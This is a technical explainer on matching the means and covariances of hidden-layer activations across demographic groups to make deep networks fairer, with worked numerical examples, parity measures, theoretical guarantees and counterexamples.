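# Matching the covariance of hidden-layer activations across groups as a way to make deep networks fair

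## Hidden activations, group covariance and statistical parity

Covariance matching is a technique for reducing the differences in how a deep network treats demographic groups, defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. A deep network is a machine-learning model that passes data about a person, such as a loan application or a photograph, through a chain of layers to make a prediction. Each layer before the last produces a vector of intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, whose distribution often differs between groups. Covariance matching changes the network so that the activations have the same average and the same covariance, a measure of how they spread, in every group. Later layers then receive more similar inputs across groups, which is intended to make their outputs differ less. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (Zuo, Zhu and Khalili, 2025)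 applies the idea to finished networks by editing their weights. Other researchers build it into training.

In face recognition, the spread of activations can differ between groups. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a vector and treats two photographs as the same person when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) reports that the vectors of African faces lie closer together than those of Caucasian faces, and links this to a higher rate of false matches. Women's vectors also lie closer together than men's. *DenseFace* (2026) reports that the local density of face vectors varies with race and gender. Closeness in angle differs from covariance, but groups that differ in one usually differ in the other.

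### From a person's data to a decision

A layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple function to each resulting number. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer then computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where h is the activation vector and each number in h is the activation of one unit.

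Suppose an applicant's data are the numbers 3 and 1, and the layer has two units. One unit subtracts the second number from the first and gets 2. The other subtracts the first from the second and gets −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The next layer receives only the activation vector, (2, 0). Real layers are wider. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) uses hidden layers of 32 or 64 units in networks that recommend medical treatments or marketing offers, and many networks have layers with thousands of units.

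The last layer usually has no ReLU and computes a weighted sum of the final activations, called the score. A regression network, which predicts a quantity such as income, outputs the score itself. A network that makes yes/no decisions gives a yes to everyone whose score reaches a threshold.

### Mean, covariance and uncentred second moment

The group mean μ is the average activation vector of a group. The group covariance is a matrix with one row and one column per unit. Its entry for units i and j is calculated by subtracting the group's mean for each unit from each person's activation on that unit, multiplying the two differences, and averaging the products over the group. The diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and the other entries measure how much two units rise and fall together. The uncentred second moment is calculated the same way but without subtracting the means, and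 it equals the group covariance plus μμᵀ.

This example illustrates these quantities for two invented groups of four people each and a layer of two units. The last row assumes that the final layer simply adds the two activations.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | (1, 1), (1, 1), (3, 3), (3, 3) |
| Group mean | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Variance of each unit | 1 | 1 |
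| Covariance between the units | 0 | 1 |
| Average square of each unit | 5 | 5 |
| Average product of the units | 4 | 5 |
| Scores | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 6, 6 |

Each unit, looked at alone, has the same mean and variance in both groups. The groups differ only in how the units go together: in group B they always agree, in group A they are unrelated. That is enough to change decisions. A threshold of 5 selects one person in four from group A and two in four from group B. Lower the threshold to 3 and the advantage reverses, with three in four from group A against two in four from group B. (The table divides by the number of people. Estimates from a sample usually divide by that number minus one, which makes no difference to the argument.)

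The subtraction of the mean is easy to overlook because writers use "second moment" loosely. Zuo and colleagues call covariance matrices "the second moments", but their formula subtracts each group's own mean. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) also centres each group on its own mean. One variant of its method transforms the activations and then removes every direction along which the groups' means or covariances differ, so what remains has the same mean and covariance in every group.

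Two groups can have the same uncentred second moment and still differ greatly. Suppose one number per person, such as a weighted sum before the ReLU, is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, but with mean +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The uncentred second moment is 1 + 1 = 2 in both, yet a threshold at 0 selects 84% of the first group and 16% of the second. The variances are also equal, so matching covariance alone would miss the difference too. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the means cannot have opposite signs, but a high mean can still offset a low variance. For example, the average square is 4 both in a group of four people with activations 0, 0, 0 and 4 and in a group where everyone has an activation of 2.

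If the groups have the same mean activation μ, the term μμᵀ is the same in every group, so equal uncentred second moments imply equal covariances. This is why most methods match the mean as well as the covariance.

### Covariance with the attribute is a different quantity

Many fairness papers use the word "covariance" for the relation between a network's numbers and the sensitive attribute itself. Code the attribute as 1 or 0, let p be the share of people coded 1, and write m₁ and m₀ for the average activation of one unit in the two groups. The average of activation times attribute is p·m₁, and the overall average activation is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The covariance is therefore

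p·m₁ − p·(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

Only the group means appear in the result, so setting this covariance to zero makes the means equal but leaves each group's spread unchanged. The covariance is already zero for both units in the table above. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing an attribute from a network's activations, proves that for any number of groups, the covariance with the attribute is zero exactly when all the group means are equal.

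Chen and colleagues use the identity to justify a training penalty on the squared covariance between the attribute and each of the network's outputs. Because of the factor p(1 − p), this penalty is weaker when the groups are unequal in size. The factor is 0.25 when the groups are of equal size and 0.09 when one group makes up a tenth of the data, so the same difference in means produces a penalty about an eighth as large in the second case.

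*Fairness Constraints* (2015) uses an early and much-cited version, the "decision boundary covariance", which is the covariance between the attribute and a person's signed distance from the line that separates yes from no. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) collects counterexamples showing that zero covariance does not guarantee equal selection rates, and traces the failure to people very far from the boundary. For example, if nine people in one group score +1 and the tenth scores −9, while all ten in the other group score 0, both groups average 0 and the covariance is 0. A threshold of 0.5 still selects 90% of the first group and nobody from the second.

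*Learning Fairer Representations with FairVIC* (Barker, Bethell and Kazakov, 2025) penalises a link between predictions and the protected attribute. *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (Cho, Cho and colleagues) removes the covariance between features for the task and features for the attribute, measured across the whole dataset. Although the names of both methods suggest covariance matching, neither makes one group's covariance equal to another's.

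### Statistical parity and its measures

Statistical parity holds when the network's output has the same distribution in every group. For yes/no decisions, this means equal selection rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists several other names for the criterion, including demographic parity and equal acceptance rate.

Some authors use the same term for a weaker condition, which requires only that the average output be equal across groups. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue for this form where the concern is a systematic shift. For example, a lender might want comparable average credit scores across groups without forcing the whole distributions to coincide. *LEACE* defines "statistical parity" as equal average outputs and proves that every linear predictor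 has this property exactly when the group means of its inputs are equal. Groups A and B in the table meet the weaker condition, since both have an average score of 4, but they fail the full criterion at every threshold that separates some people from others.

The selection-rate gap, the difference between two groups' shares of positive decisions, depends on the threshold. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) points out that parity at one threshold need not hold at another, and proposes "strong" demographic parity, in which the score itself is independent of the group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance measures how far a network is from strong demographic parity. It is the largest difference, over all values t, between the shares of each group with an output of t or less. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when all of one group's outputs lie below all of the other's.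 It also equals the largest selection-rate gap that any single threshold could produce, so it suits a score whose use has not been decided. The KS distance is 0.25 for groups A and B, and 0.68 for the two normal groups with means +1 and −1.

Published "parity gaps" are not always comparable, because papers compute them from different model outputs. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) lists three: the raw scores, the probabilities derived from them, and the final classes. Its theorem bounds the distance between groups' average raw scores, but its experiments report the gap in predicted classes, which can be large even when that distance is small.

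None of these measures accounts for whether the decisions are correct, but the true-positive rate does. It is the share of a class's true members that the network assigns to that class, and the true-positive-rate gap is the difference in that share between groups. Parity can create such a gap. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group qualify for a loan and 20 of 100 in another, and a lender approves 40 from each, choosing qualified applicants wherever possible. Selection rates are equal, but only 40 of the 60 qualified people in the first group get a loan, compared with all 20 in the second, a gap of 33 percentage points. Each group has an error rate of 20%, and no rule with equal selection rates could bring the sum of the two error rates below 40%. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) state in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that, under parity, the two groups' error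 rates always add up to at least the difference between their true shares of positives.

### Why act on a hidden layer

Everything a network computes after a hidden layer depends on the person only through that layer's activations. If the activation vector has the same distribution in every group, so does any quantity computed from it. Parikh and colleagues prove from this premise that both scores and thresholded decisions satisfy statistical parity, and Chen and colleagues prove it for any output layer. Parity would therefore survive if someone later retrained the last layer or moved the threshold. This is the case for equalising activations, even though equalising final decisions directly would seem simpler.

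The argument holds only if later layers don't receive the group as an extra input and no connection carries earlier values around the layer, as shortcut connections do in many modern networks. If a network has such connections, the "hidden layer" must also include the values they carry past that point.

There are also practical reasons to correct a hidden layer rather than the output. A hidden layer typically has more dimensions, which Chen and colleagues expect to make it easier to remove information about the group while keeping what the decision needs. The same activations may also serve several tasks, as Mogharabin and colleagues stress, and a correction at one output would not carry over to the others.

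The proofs, however, assume that the whole distribution of activations is equal across groups. For a layer of 64 units, matching means and covariances equalises 64 averages and 2,080 distinct covariance entries. These determine the whole distribution only in special cases, such as when the activations are normally distributed.

### Measuring the distance between two covariances

To reduce a difference in covariance, a method needs to measure its size as a single number. This is usually the squared Frobenius distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two covariance matrices. Groups A and B have the same variances, but the two off-diagonal entries each differ by 1, so the distance is 2. Zuo and colleagues apply this measure to the numbers a layer produces just after multiplying by its weights.

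The distance depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by c multiplies each covariance entry by c² and the squared distance by c⁴. Halving the activations in the table cuts the distance from 2 to 0.125, and dividing them by ten cuts it by a factor of 10,000. The decisions need not change. When the activations are halved, the scores in both groups are halved too, so people stay in the same order and a threshold of 2.5 selects the same people as a threshold of 5 did before. The KS distance is still 0.25. A ReLU network can also undo the shrinkage by using larger weights in the next layer, which leaves its outputs unchanged.

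This happens in practice. In *Deep CORAL*, Sun and Saenko (2016) used the CORAL loss, a scaled version of the same distance, to train networks to align images from different sources. They found that the loss was very small at the start of training, before anything had aligned the two sources, because the last layer began with tiny random weights.

Reducing the variance of activations is also a different aim from equalising it across groups. *FairProp* (2026), a method for graph neural networks, penalises the sum of the within-group variances. If that penalty reduces one group's variance from 2 to 0.02 and another's from 1 to 0.01, the squared difference falls from 1 to 0.0001, but the first group's variance is still twice the second's. Dividing the squared distance between the groups' covariances by the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of squared entries) of the covariance for all people together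 cancels the factor c⁴ that comes from multiplying activations by c. This allows a fair comparison between networks whose activations differ in size.

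## What equal means and covariances guarantee

If a layer's activations have the same mean and covariance in every group, any score that is a weighted sum of them also has the same mean and variance in every group. Full statistical parity needs a further assumption about the shape of the distributions, usually that they are normal.

### Scores that are weighted sums

Let the last layer compute the score s = wᵀh + b, where h is the activation vector, w holds the weights and b is a constant. In a group whose activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, the score has mean wᵀμ + b and variance wᵀΣw. If μ and Σ are the same in every group, the score's mean and variance are too, whatever the weights. If someone retrained only the last layer for a different task, the new score would therefore still have the same mean and variance in every group.

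Conversely, if every weighted sum of the activations has the same mean and variance in both groups, every entry of μ and Σ must match. A weight of 1 on one unit and 0 on the rest gives that unit's mean and variance, so these must match. A weight of 1 on each of two units and 0 on the rest gives a variance equal to the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, so their covariance must match too. Groups A and B in the earlier table don't have equal means and variances for every weighted sum, because the sum of the two activations has variance 2 in group A and 4 in group B.

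Equal averages alone put no useful limit on the selection-rate gap, because a few people far below the threshold can offset many just above it. If the variances are also equal, the gap is limited when the threshold is far from the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of a group can score k or more standard deviations above its mean. The selection-rate gap at a threshold that high therefore cannot exceed 50 percentage points for k = 1, 20 points for k = 2 and 10 points for k = 3. The same limits apply to thresholds equally far below the mean.

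These limits are loose. A gap of 20 points at k = 2 can occur if a fifth of one group scores exactly at the threshold and nobody in the other group reaches it. In a normal distribution, only 2.3% of people score that high. As the threshold nears the mean, the limit approaches 100 points and rules out almost nothing.

### Guessing the group from the activations

Equal moments also limit how well a predictor can guess a person's group. *LEACE* proves that the group means are equal exactly when, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the group has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Equal group means also make the covariance between the activations and the attribute zero. A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, and it is convex if the penalty for an average of several predictions is never larger than the average of their penalties. Squared error and cross-entropy,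 the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

The proof starts with any linear predictor and replaces each person's prediction with the average for that person's group. This cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction equals the prediction at the group's mean activation. If the groups share one mean, everyone gets the same prediction, so some constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

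The proof of the converse for two groups starts from the best constant guess, which gives everyone the probability p of belonging to the group coded 1. Suppose one unit has average activation m₁ in that group and m₀ in the other, and we add ε times the unit's activation to the predicted log-odds. At ε = 0, the derivative of the expected cross-entropy with respect to ε is −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), which is minus the covariance between the unit and the attribute. If the averages differ, this derivative is not zero, so a small ε of the right sign gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant guess.

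### Why spread affects averages

Later layers are not linear, and even the average after a ReLU depends on the spread of its input. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is normal with mean 0 in both groups, but has standard deviation 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. For a standard deviation of σ, the average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, so the groups average about 0.40 and 0.80. A threshold at 1 selects 16% of the first group and 31% of the second.

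If the weighted sum has mean m instead of 0, the average after the ReLU is mΦ(m/σ) + σφ(m/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. This average depends only on m and σ, so for normal weighted sums, matching the mean and variance before the ReLU is enough to match the average after it.

The covariance between units matters for the same reason. Suppose the next layer adds the two units' activations, subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU. The results are 0, 0, 0 and 1 in group A, and 0, 0, 1 and 1 in group B. Each unit had the same mean and variance in both groups, but the average result is 0.25 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

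One response is to equalise the group means again at every layer, a procedure that *LEACE* introduces for language models as "concept scrubbing". Any linear score read from a treated layer then has the same average in each group, but its spread can still differ between groups, so selection rates can differ too.

The groups with standard deviations 1 and 2 have equal means, so no linear predictor can achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. But if the groups are equal in size, the rule "guess the second group for anyone above 1.36, and the first group otherwise" is right 58% of the time. The guarantee about guessing doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. Activations can therefore pass the linear test in *LEACE* even when a threshold on one unit separates the groups better than chance.

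Making the spread within each group small also limits the gap, even if the spreads are not equal. In *FairSSL*, Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that compute a score as a weighted sum of activations and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid function. They bound the departure from equal selection rates by the difference between the groups' average scores plus the average deviation of scores within each group. The gap in average predicted probabilities is at most a quarter of the sum of these terms, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4.

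For yes/no decisions, the constants in the bound must depend on the scale of the scores. Halving every score halves the right-hand side, but a threshold at 0 still selects the same people, so making the spread of scores small is no substitute for making it equal across groups.

### Normal activations and full parity

Let x be the vector a layer receives and z = Wx the vector it computes before any ReLU. Zuo and colleagues prove that if x is normally distributed in each group and z has the same mean and covariance in both groups, then the network's prediction is independent of the group, which is full statistical parity.

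The proof uses normality twice. Any linear transformation of a normal vector is normal, so z is normal in each group. The mean and covariance of a normal vector determine its distribution, so z has the same distribution in both groups. The rest of the argument does not need normality. The prediction depends on the person only through z, so it also has the same distribution in both groups.

This last step holds no matter what the later layers compute. Zuo and colleagues rely on this when they edit one layer's weights and then refit the last layer to recover accuracy.

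The assumption that x is normal is hard to satisfy. In the paper's experiments, the edited layer receives the output of a ReLU, which is never negative and often exactly 0, so it cannot be normal. But the proof needs only z to be normal, and normal inputs are just one way to ensure that. A weighted sum of many units can be close to normal even when the units are not, as long as no small group of units dominates the sum and the units do not depend too strongly on one another. However, the entries of z must be jointly normal, which is a stronger condition than each entry being normal on its own.

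The lemma's conclusion also holds under a weaker condition than normality, namely that the vectors z of both groups belong to the same "location-scale family". *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2023) uses these families. Each one contains every distribution that can be obtained by shifting one starting distribution and multiplying it by a positive definite matrix, which stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular directions. Two members of a family with the same mean and covariance are the same distribution. For example, two uniform distributions on a line are identical if their means and variances agree, but a uniform distribution is never identical to a normal one. The assumption must concern z itself, since a linear layer can take a distribution out of its family.

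In practice, a method makes the moments only nearly equal. For a single normally distributed score, small errors do little harm. The KS distance is 0.04 if the standard deviations are equal and the means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, and about 0.02 if the means are equal and one standard deviation is 10% larger than the other.

Small errors in matching the groups' covariances can add up across a wide layer and produce a large difference in decisions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent normal units with mean 0, and each has standard deviation 1 in one group and 1.1 in the other. If a later part of the network approximates the sum of their squares, its output averages about 1,000 in the first group and 1,210 in the second, with standard deviations of only about 45 and 54. A threshold at 1,095 then selects about 2% of the first group and more than 98% of the second. With 64 units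 and a threshold at 70, the figures are about 28% and 69%.

### Polynomial predictors

Even when activations are not normally distributed, equal moments give an exact guarantee for a limited class of predictors. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem about linear predictors to polynomials. A polynomial predictor of degree N computes a weighted sum of products of up to N activations, plus a constant. For N = 2 it has the form hᵀAh + bᵀh + c, which combines single activations, their squares and products of pairs. The moments of order n are the group averages of all products of n activations.

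If all moments of orders 1 to N are equal across groups, no polynomial of degree N can predict the group with a lower expected convex loss than the best constant prediction. The proof is the same as for linear predictors, but with more terms. Replacing each prediction with the group's average prediction cannot raise the expected loss. This average is a weighted sum of the group's moments, so it is the same in every group.

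Quirke and Belrose also prove the converse for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. With two groups, the argument about ε also applies. If a product of activations averages q₁ in one group and q₀ in the other, adding a small multiple of it to the log-odds changes the loss at the rate −p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀). So if the groups differ in any moment up to order N, some polynomial of degree N achieves a lower loss than the constant guess.

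The moments of orders 1 and 2 (the mean and the uncentred second moment) are equal across groups exactly when the mean and covariance are. Matching the mean and covariance therefore ensures that no quadratic predictor of the group has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 2, a rule based on the squared activation can guess the second group for anyone above 1.36 or below −1.36, and it is right 66% of the time. A quadratic predictor also beats the constant guess on cross-entropy in this example, but none can once the variances are equal.

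The same reasoning applies to scores that predict something other than the group. If the groups have equal means and covariances, any linear score has the same average and variance in both. A quadratic score, such as a person's squared distance from a fixed point like the centre of a cluster, also has the same average in both groups, but its variance can differ because it depends on averages of products of four activations.

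For N = 2, the theorem does not cover cubic predictors, which can use a difference in skewness, or ReLU networks, which are not polynomials. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on data with matched moments to see how much such networks could still learn, and the results were mixed.

Matching higher moments would extend the guarantee, but the number of moments grows quickly. A layer of 64 units has 2,080 moments of order 2, 45,760 of order 3 and 766,480 of order 4. Zuo and colleagues say their method could extend to higher moments. Xu and Strohmer warn that noise in the data makes higher moments very hard to verify or enforce. They also note that bounded variables have equal distributions exactly when all their moments are equal, so matching every moment, beyond the first two, would give full parity.

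They add that equal means and covariances prevent any unsupervised method that uses only those two quantities from distinguishing the groups, citing principal component analysis (PCA) and K-means as examples. PCA is a correct example because it finds the directions of greatest variance from the covariance matrix, but K-means, which divides data into clusters around central points, also depends on other features of the distribution. Suppose an activation is −1 or +1 with equal probability in one group and normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in the other. With two clusters, K-means puts the centres at −1 and +1 in the first group, but at about −0.80 and +0.80 in the second.

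### Equal moments and the true distance between groups

The Wasserstein distance lets us compare a difference in moments with the difference between whole distributions. Suppose we pair the people in one group with those in the other, splitting people into fractions if the groups differ in size, and then average the squared distance between the activation vectors in each pair. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂², is the smallest such average over all possible pairings.

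Means and covariances give a lower limit on W₂, but an upper limit would be useful for fairness. If the later layers never change their output by more than L times the change in the activations, the groups' average outputs differ by at most L·W₂.

For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared distance has the closed form

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂) − 2 tr((Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

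where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root. Quirke and Belrose cite a classical result that, for any two distributions with these means and covariances, the true squared distance is at least this large. The two are equal only when a particular map, made of a matrix multiplication and a shift, turns one distribution into the other. A positive value therefore proves that the groups differ by at least that much. A value of zero proves only that their means and covariances agree.

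In the K-means example, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives 0. The best pairing matches +1 with the positive half of the normal distribution and −1 with the negative half, so the true squared distance is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that uses only the variance of each unit. The method trains medical models for patients who have had different sets of tests, and pulls each group's activations towards shared normal distributions, one for each outcome. The paper shows that its penalty, which compares means and variances unit by unit, never exceeds the true squared distance to the shared distribution.

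The proof needs only one inequality. Take any pairing and look at one unit, with values a and b in the two groups, means m and m′, and standard deviations σ and σ′. The average of (a − b)² is

(m − m′)² + σ² + σ′² − 2 Cov(a, b).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance is at most σσ′, so the average is at least (m − m′)² + (σ − σ′)². Summing over the units gives a lower bound that holds for every pairing, including the best one.

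Ignoring the covariances between units weakens the bound. For groups A and B in the table, the version that uses only each unit's mean and variance gives 0, because these are the same in both groups. The version with the full covariance gives 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. The true squared distance is 2, because half of group A must move a squared distance of 4 and the other half can stay in place.

### The cheapest way to equalise two moments

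If a method knows each person's group, it can make the means and covariances exactly equal with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by a shift. Many such maps would work. Quirke and Belrose and Xu and Strohmer give the one that moves the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For a group with mean μ and an invertible covariance Σ, the map is

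T(h) = μ* + A(h − μ), with A = Σ^(−½) (Σ^½ Σ* Σ^½)^½ Σ^(−½),

where μ* and Σ* are the target mean and covariance. Multiplying out AΣA gives Σ*, so every group ends up with the target moments. The best μ* is the average of the group means, weighted by group size. The best Σ* solves an equation in which it equals the weighted average of the matrices (Σ*^½ Σ Σ*^½)^½ over the groups, and a simple iteration finds it.

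With one activation, the matrix A reduces to the target standard deviation divided by the group's standard deviation, and the best target standard deviation is the weighted average of the groups' standard deviations. Suppose two groups of equal size have means 2 and 4 and standard deviations 1 and 3. The target mean is then 3 and the target standard deviation is 2. The map is 3 + 2(h − 2) for the first group and 3 + (2/3)(h − 4) for the second.

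Each group moves by an average squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, this is the smallest average squared distance possible for any map, affine or not, that changes the mean by 1 and the standard deviation by 1. Averaging the variances instead would give a target standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, and a slightly larger average squared distance of 2.06 across the groups.

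The map preserves each person's position relative to their group. An activation of 3 in the first group and an activation of 7 in the second are each one standard deviation above their group's mean, and the map sends both to 5. It sends an activation of 3 in the second group to about 2.33, so two people with the same original activation can receive different values because they belong to different groups.

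Xu and Strohmer apply the map to predictions and calculate how much it increases the error. If the original predictions are the best possible predictions of an outcome, moving them by an average squared distance of 2 raises the mean squared error by exactly 2. Among all predictors whose mean and covariance are equal across groups, the mapped predictions have the lowest error. If the original predictions are normally distributed in each group, the mapped predictions also have full statistical parity, with the smallest possible increase in error. For other distributions, exact parity increases the error at least as much as matching the mean and covariance does, because the distance between distributions is at least as large as the distance computed from their means and covariances.

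An affine map cannot make differently shaped distributions equal. It stretches and shifts a distribution, so a group with a long upper tail still has one relative to its spread. The map can also make the group easier to identify. In the example, an activation of exactly 0, which is common after a ReLU, becomes −1 in the first group and 1/3 in the second. If many people had a 0, their new values reveal their group. Quirke and Belrose describe the general risk that a group-dependent transformation can add information about the group to higher-order statistics while equalising the first two moments.

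Applying the map also requires knowing each person's group when the network makes its decision. Zuo and colleagues avoid this by editing weights that the network uses for everyone, but a shared linear map is less flexible than a separate map for each group. In the one-dimensional example, multiplying every activation by c gives standard deviations of |c| and 3|c|, which are equal only if c is 0, and that erases the activation. With several units, a shared map can keep combinations of activations that already vary equally in both groups.

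## Equal means and covariances with unequal outcomes

Two groups can have the same mean and covariance at a layer and still receive positive decisions at very different rates. The risk is greatest when the activations form tight clusters, which accurate classifiers tend to produce.

### Two clusters with different shares

Suppose a layer sorts people into two tight clusters, "yes" and "no". On the line that joins them, "no" is at 0 and "yes" is at 1. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are in "yes" (these are new groups, not the ones in the earlier table). Group A then has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and group B has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups mean 0 and variance 1. This puts A's clusters at +1 and −1, and B's at +2 and −0.5. The moments now match, but the selection rates do not:

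| Threshold after rescaling | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 20% |

Before the rescaling, any threshold between the clusters selected 50% of A and 20% of B, so the KS distance was 0.30. After the rescaling, the gap at the shared mean is still 30 points, but a threshold between −1 and −0.5 selects half of A and all of B, so the KS distance rises to 0.50. The average after a ReLU is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so the next layer no longer receives equal means.

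Other shares give the same result. If a share p of a group is in the "yes" cluster, rescaling puts that cluster at √((1 − p)/p) and the other at −√(p/(1 − p)). A threshold at 0 falls between them and selects exactly the share p. The average after a ReLU is √(p(1 − p)), so comparing this average across groups can miss a difference in selection rates. For groups with shares of 20% and 80%, the average is 0.4 in both, although their selection rates differ by 60 percentage points.

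The rescaling is an affine map, so it keeps the shape of each group's distribution. The skewness, the average cube of the standardised score, is still 0 in A and 1.5 in B.

The example works only because the clusters end up at different positions in the two groups. If both groups' clusters stayed at 0 and 1, each group's mean would equal the share of its members in the "yes" cluster, so equal means would imply equal selection rates. A map that uses each person's group, such as the affine map in the previous section, gives each group its own positions. A network that can infer the group from its input could learn to do the same, but a single linear map applied to everyone cannot. When the shares differ, such a map can equalise the means only by moving both clusters to the same point, which erases the distinction between "yes" and "no".

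### Base rates and the width of the clusters

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly belong to the positive class. A classifier that is right about everyone puts exactly that share in "yes", so unequal base rates lead straight to the example. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, express the connection as an identity. If the base rates are p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the difference between the groups' activation distributions is

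p₁δ₊ + (1 − p₁)δ₋ + (p₁ − p₂)ω.

Here δ₊ is the difference between the groups among people in the positive class, δ₋ is the difference between the groups among people in the negative class, and ω is the difference between the two classes within the second group. If the groups are identical within each class, the first two terms are zero, but the third is small only if the base rates are close or the activations barely distinguish the classes.

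For yes/no decisions, their result sets a minimum for the sum of the selection-rate gap and the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The minimum is the difference in base rates multiplied by (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate), using either group's rates. With base rates of 50% and 20% and no errors, the minimum is 30 percentage points, which is the gap in the example before rescaling.

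In the extreme form of clustering, called "neural collapse", the last layer's activations converge to a single point for each class. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) describes it as a feature of the final phase of training with cross-entropy, and cites studies of similar behaviour in intermediate layers. According to *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024), real models approach this state but do not fully reach it.

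Ordinary training may stop well short of collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the spread within classes on four standard datasets, using a ResNet-50 for the images in Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT model for the text in CivilComments and MultiNLI. It found no strong evidence of collapse on any of them within the usual number of training steps.

The width of the clusters matters a great deal. In the table below, the shares are still 50% and 20%, but each cluster is now normally distributed. Its width is its standard deviation divided by the distance between the cluster centres.

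| Cluster width | KS distance before matching | KS distance after matching | Selection-rate gap at the shared mean after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 30 points |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 28 points |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 points |

At a width of 0.5, the clusters overlap so much that each group's scores have a single peak, and matching reduces the KS distance by about three quarters. At a width of 0.1, matching slightly increases the KS distance. Matching two moments therefore helps most when the classifier is unsure about many people.

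### The largest possible gap

Cantelli's inequality, which gave the limits in the previous section, has a short proof. Let X be a score with mean 0 and variance 1, and let u be any nonnegative number. Whenever X is at least k, (X + u)² is at least (k + u)². The average of (X + u)² is 1 + u², so the share of people with X at or above k is at most (1 + u²)/(k + u)². Setting u = 1/k gives the bound 1/(1 + k²).

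The mean and variance alone cannot give a tighter limit. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the distribution that reaches this limit, with a share 1/(1 + k²) of people at k and everyone else at −1/k. For k = 2, 20% are at +2 and 80% are at −0.5, as in group B. Nobody in group A scores as high as 2, so a threshold there produces the full 20-point gap the inequality allows.

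When the threshold is near the mean, the gap in selection rates can be almost 100 percentage points. Suppose 99% of one group score about 0.1 and 1% score about −10, while 99% of the other group score about −0.1 and 1% score about +10. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, yet a threshold at 0 selects 99% of the first and 1% of the second. Each group's scores form two clusters, and the "yes" cluster contains 99% of the first group and 1% of the second. Matching can therefore, in the worst case, leave the original gap between two very unequal groups unchanged.

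Matching the covariance of a whole layer gives no tighter limit than matching the variance of one score. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) presents the Marshall–Olkin bound, which covers vectors with mean 0, variance 1 in every unit and no covariance between units. Suppose the network selects everyone whose vector lies in a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the region's nearest point is at distance Δ from the mean, the largest share of a group that can lie inside it is 1/(1 + Δ²), the same formula as for one score.

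### What further moments would add

The kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised score, is an obvious next statistic to match. It is 3 for a normal distribution, 1 for group A and 3.25 for group B. In *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated how much an upper limit on kurtosis improves Cantelli's inequality. If the kurtosis is at most 3, the largest share that can score at least two standard deviations above the mean falls only from 20% to 2/11, or about 18%. For thresholds between roughly 0.52 and 1.93 standard deviations above the mean, limiting the kurtosis to 3 does not improve the inequality at all.

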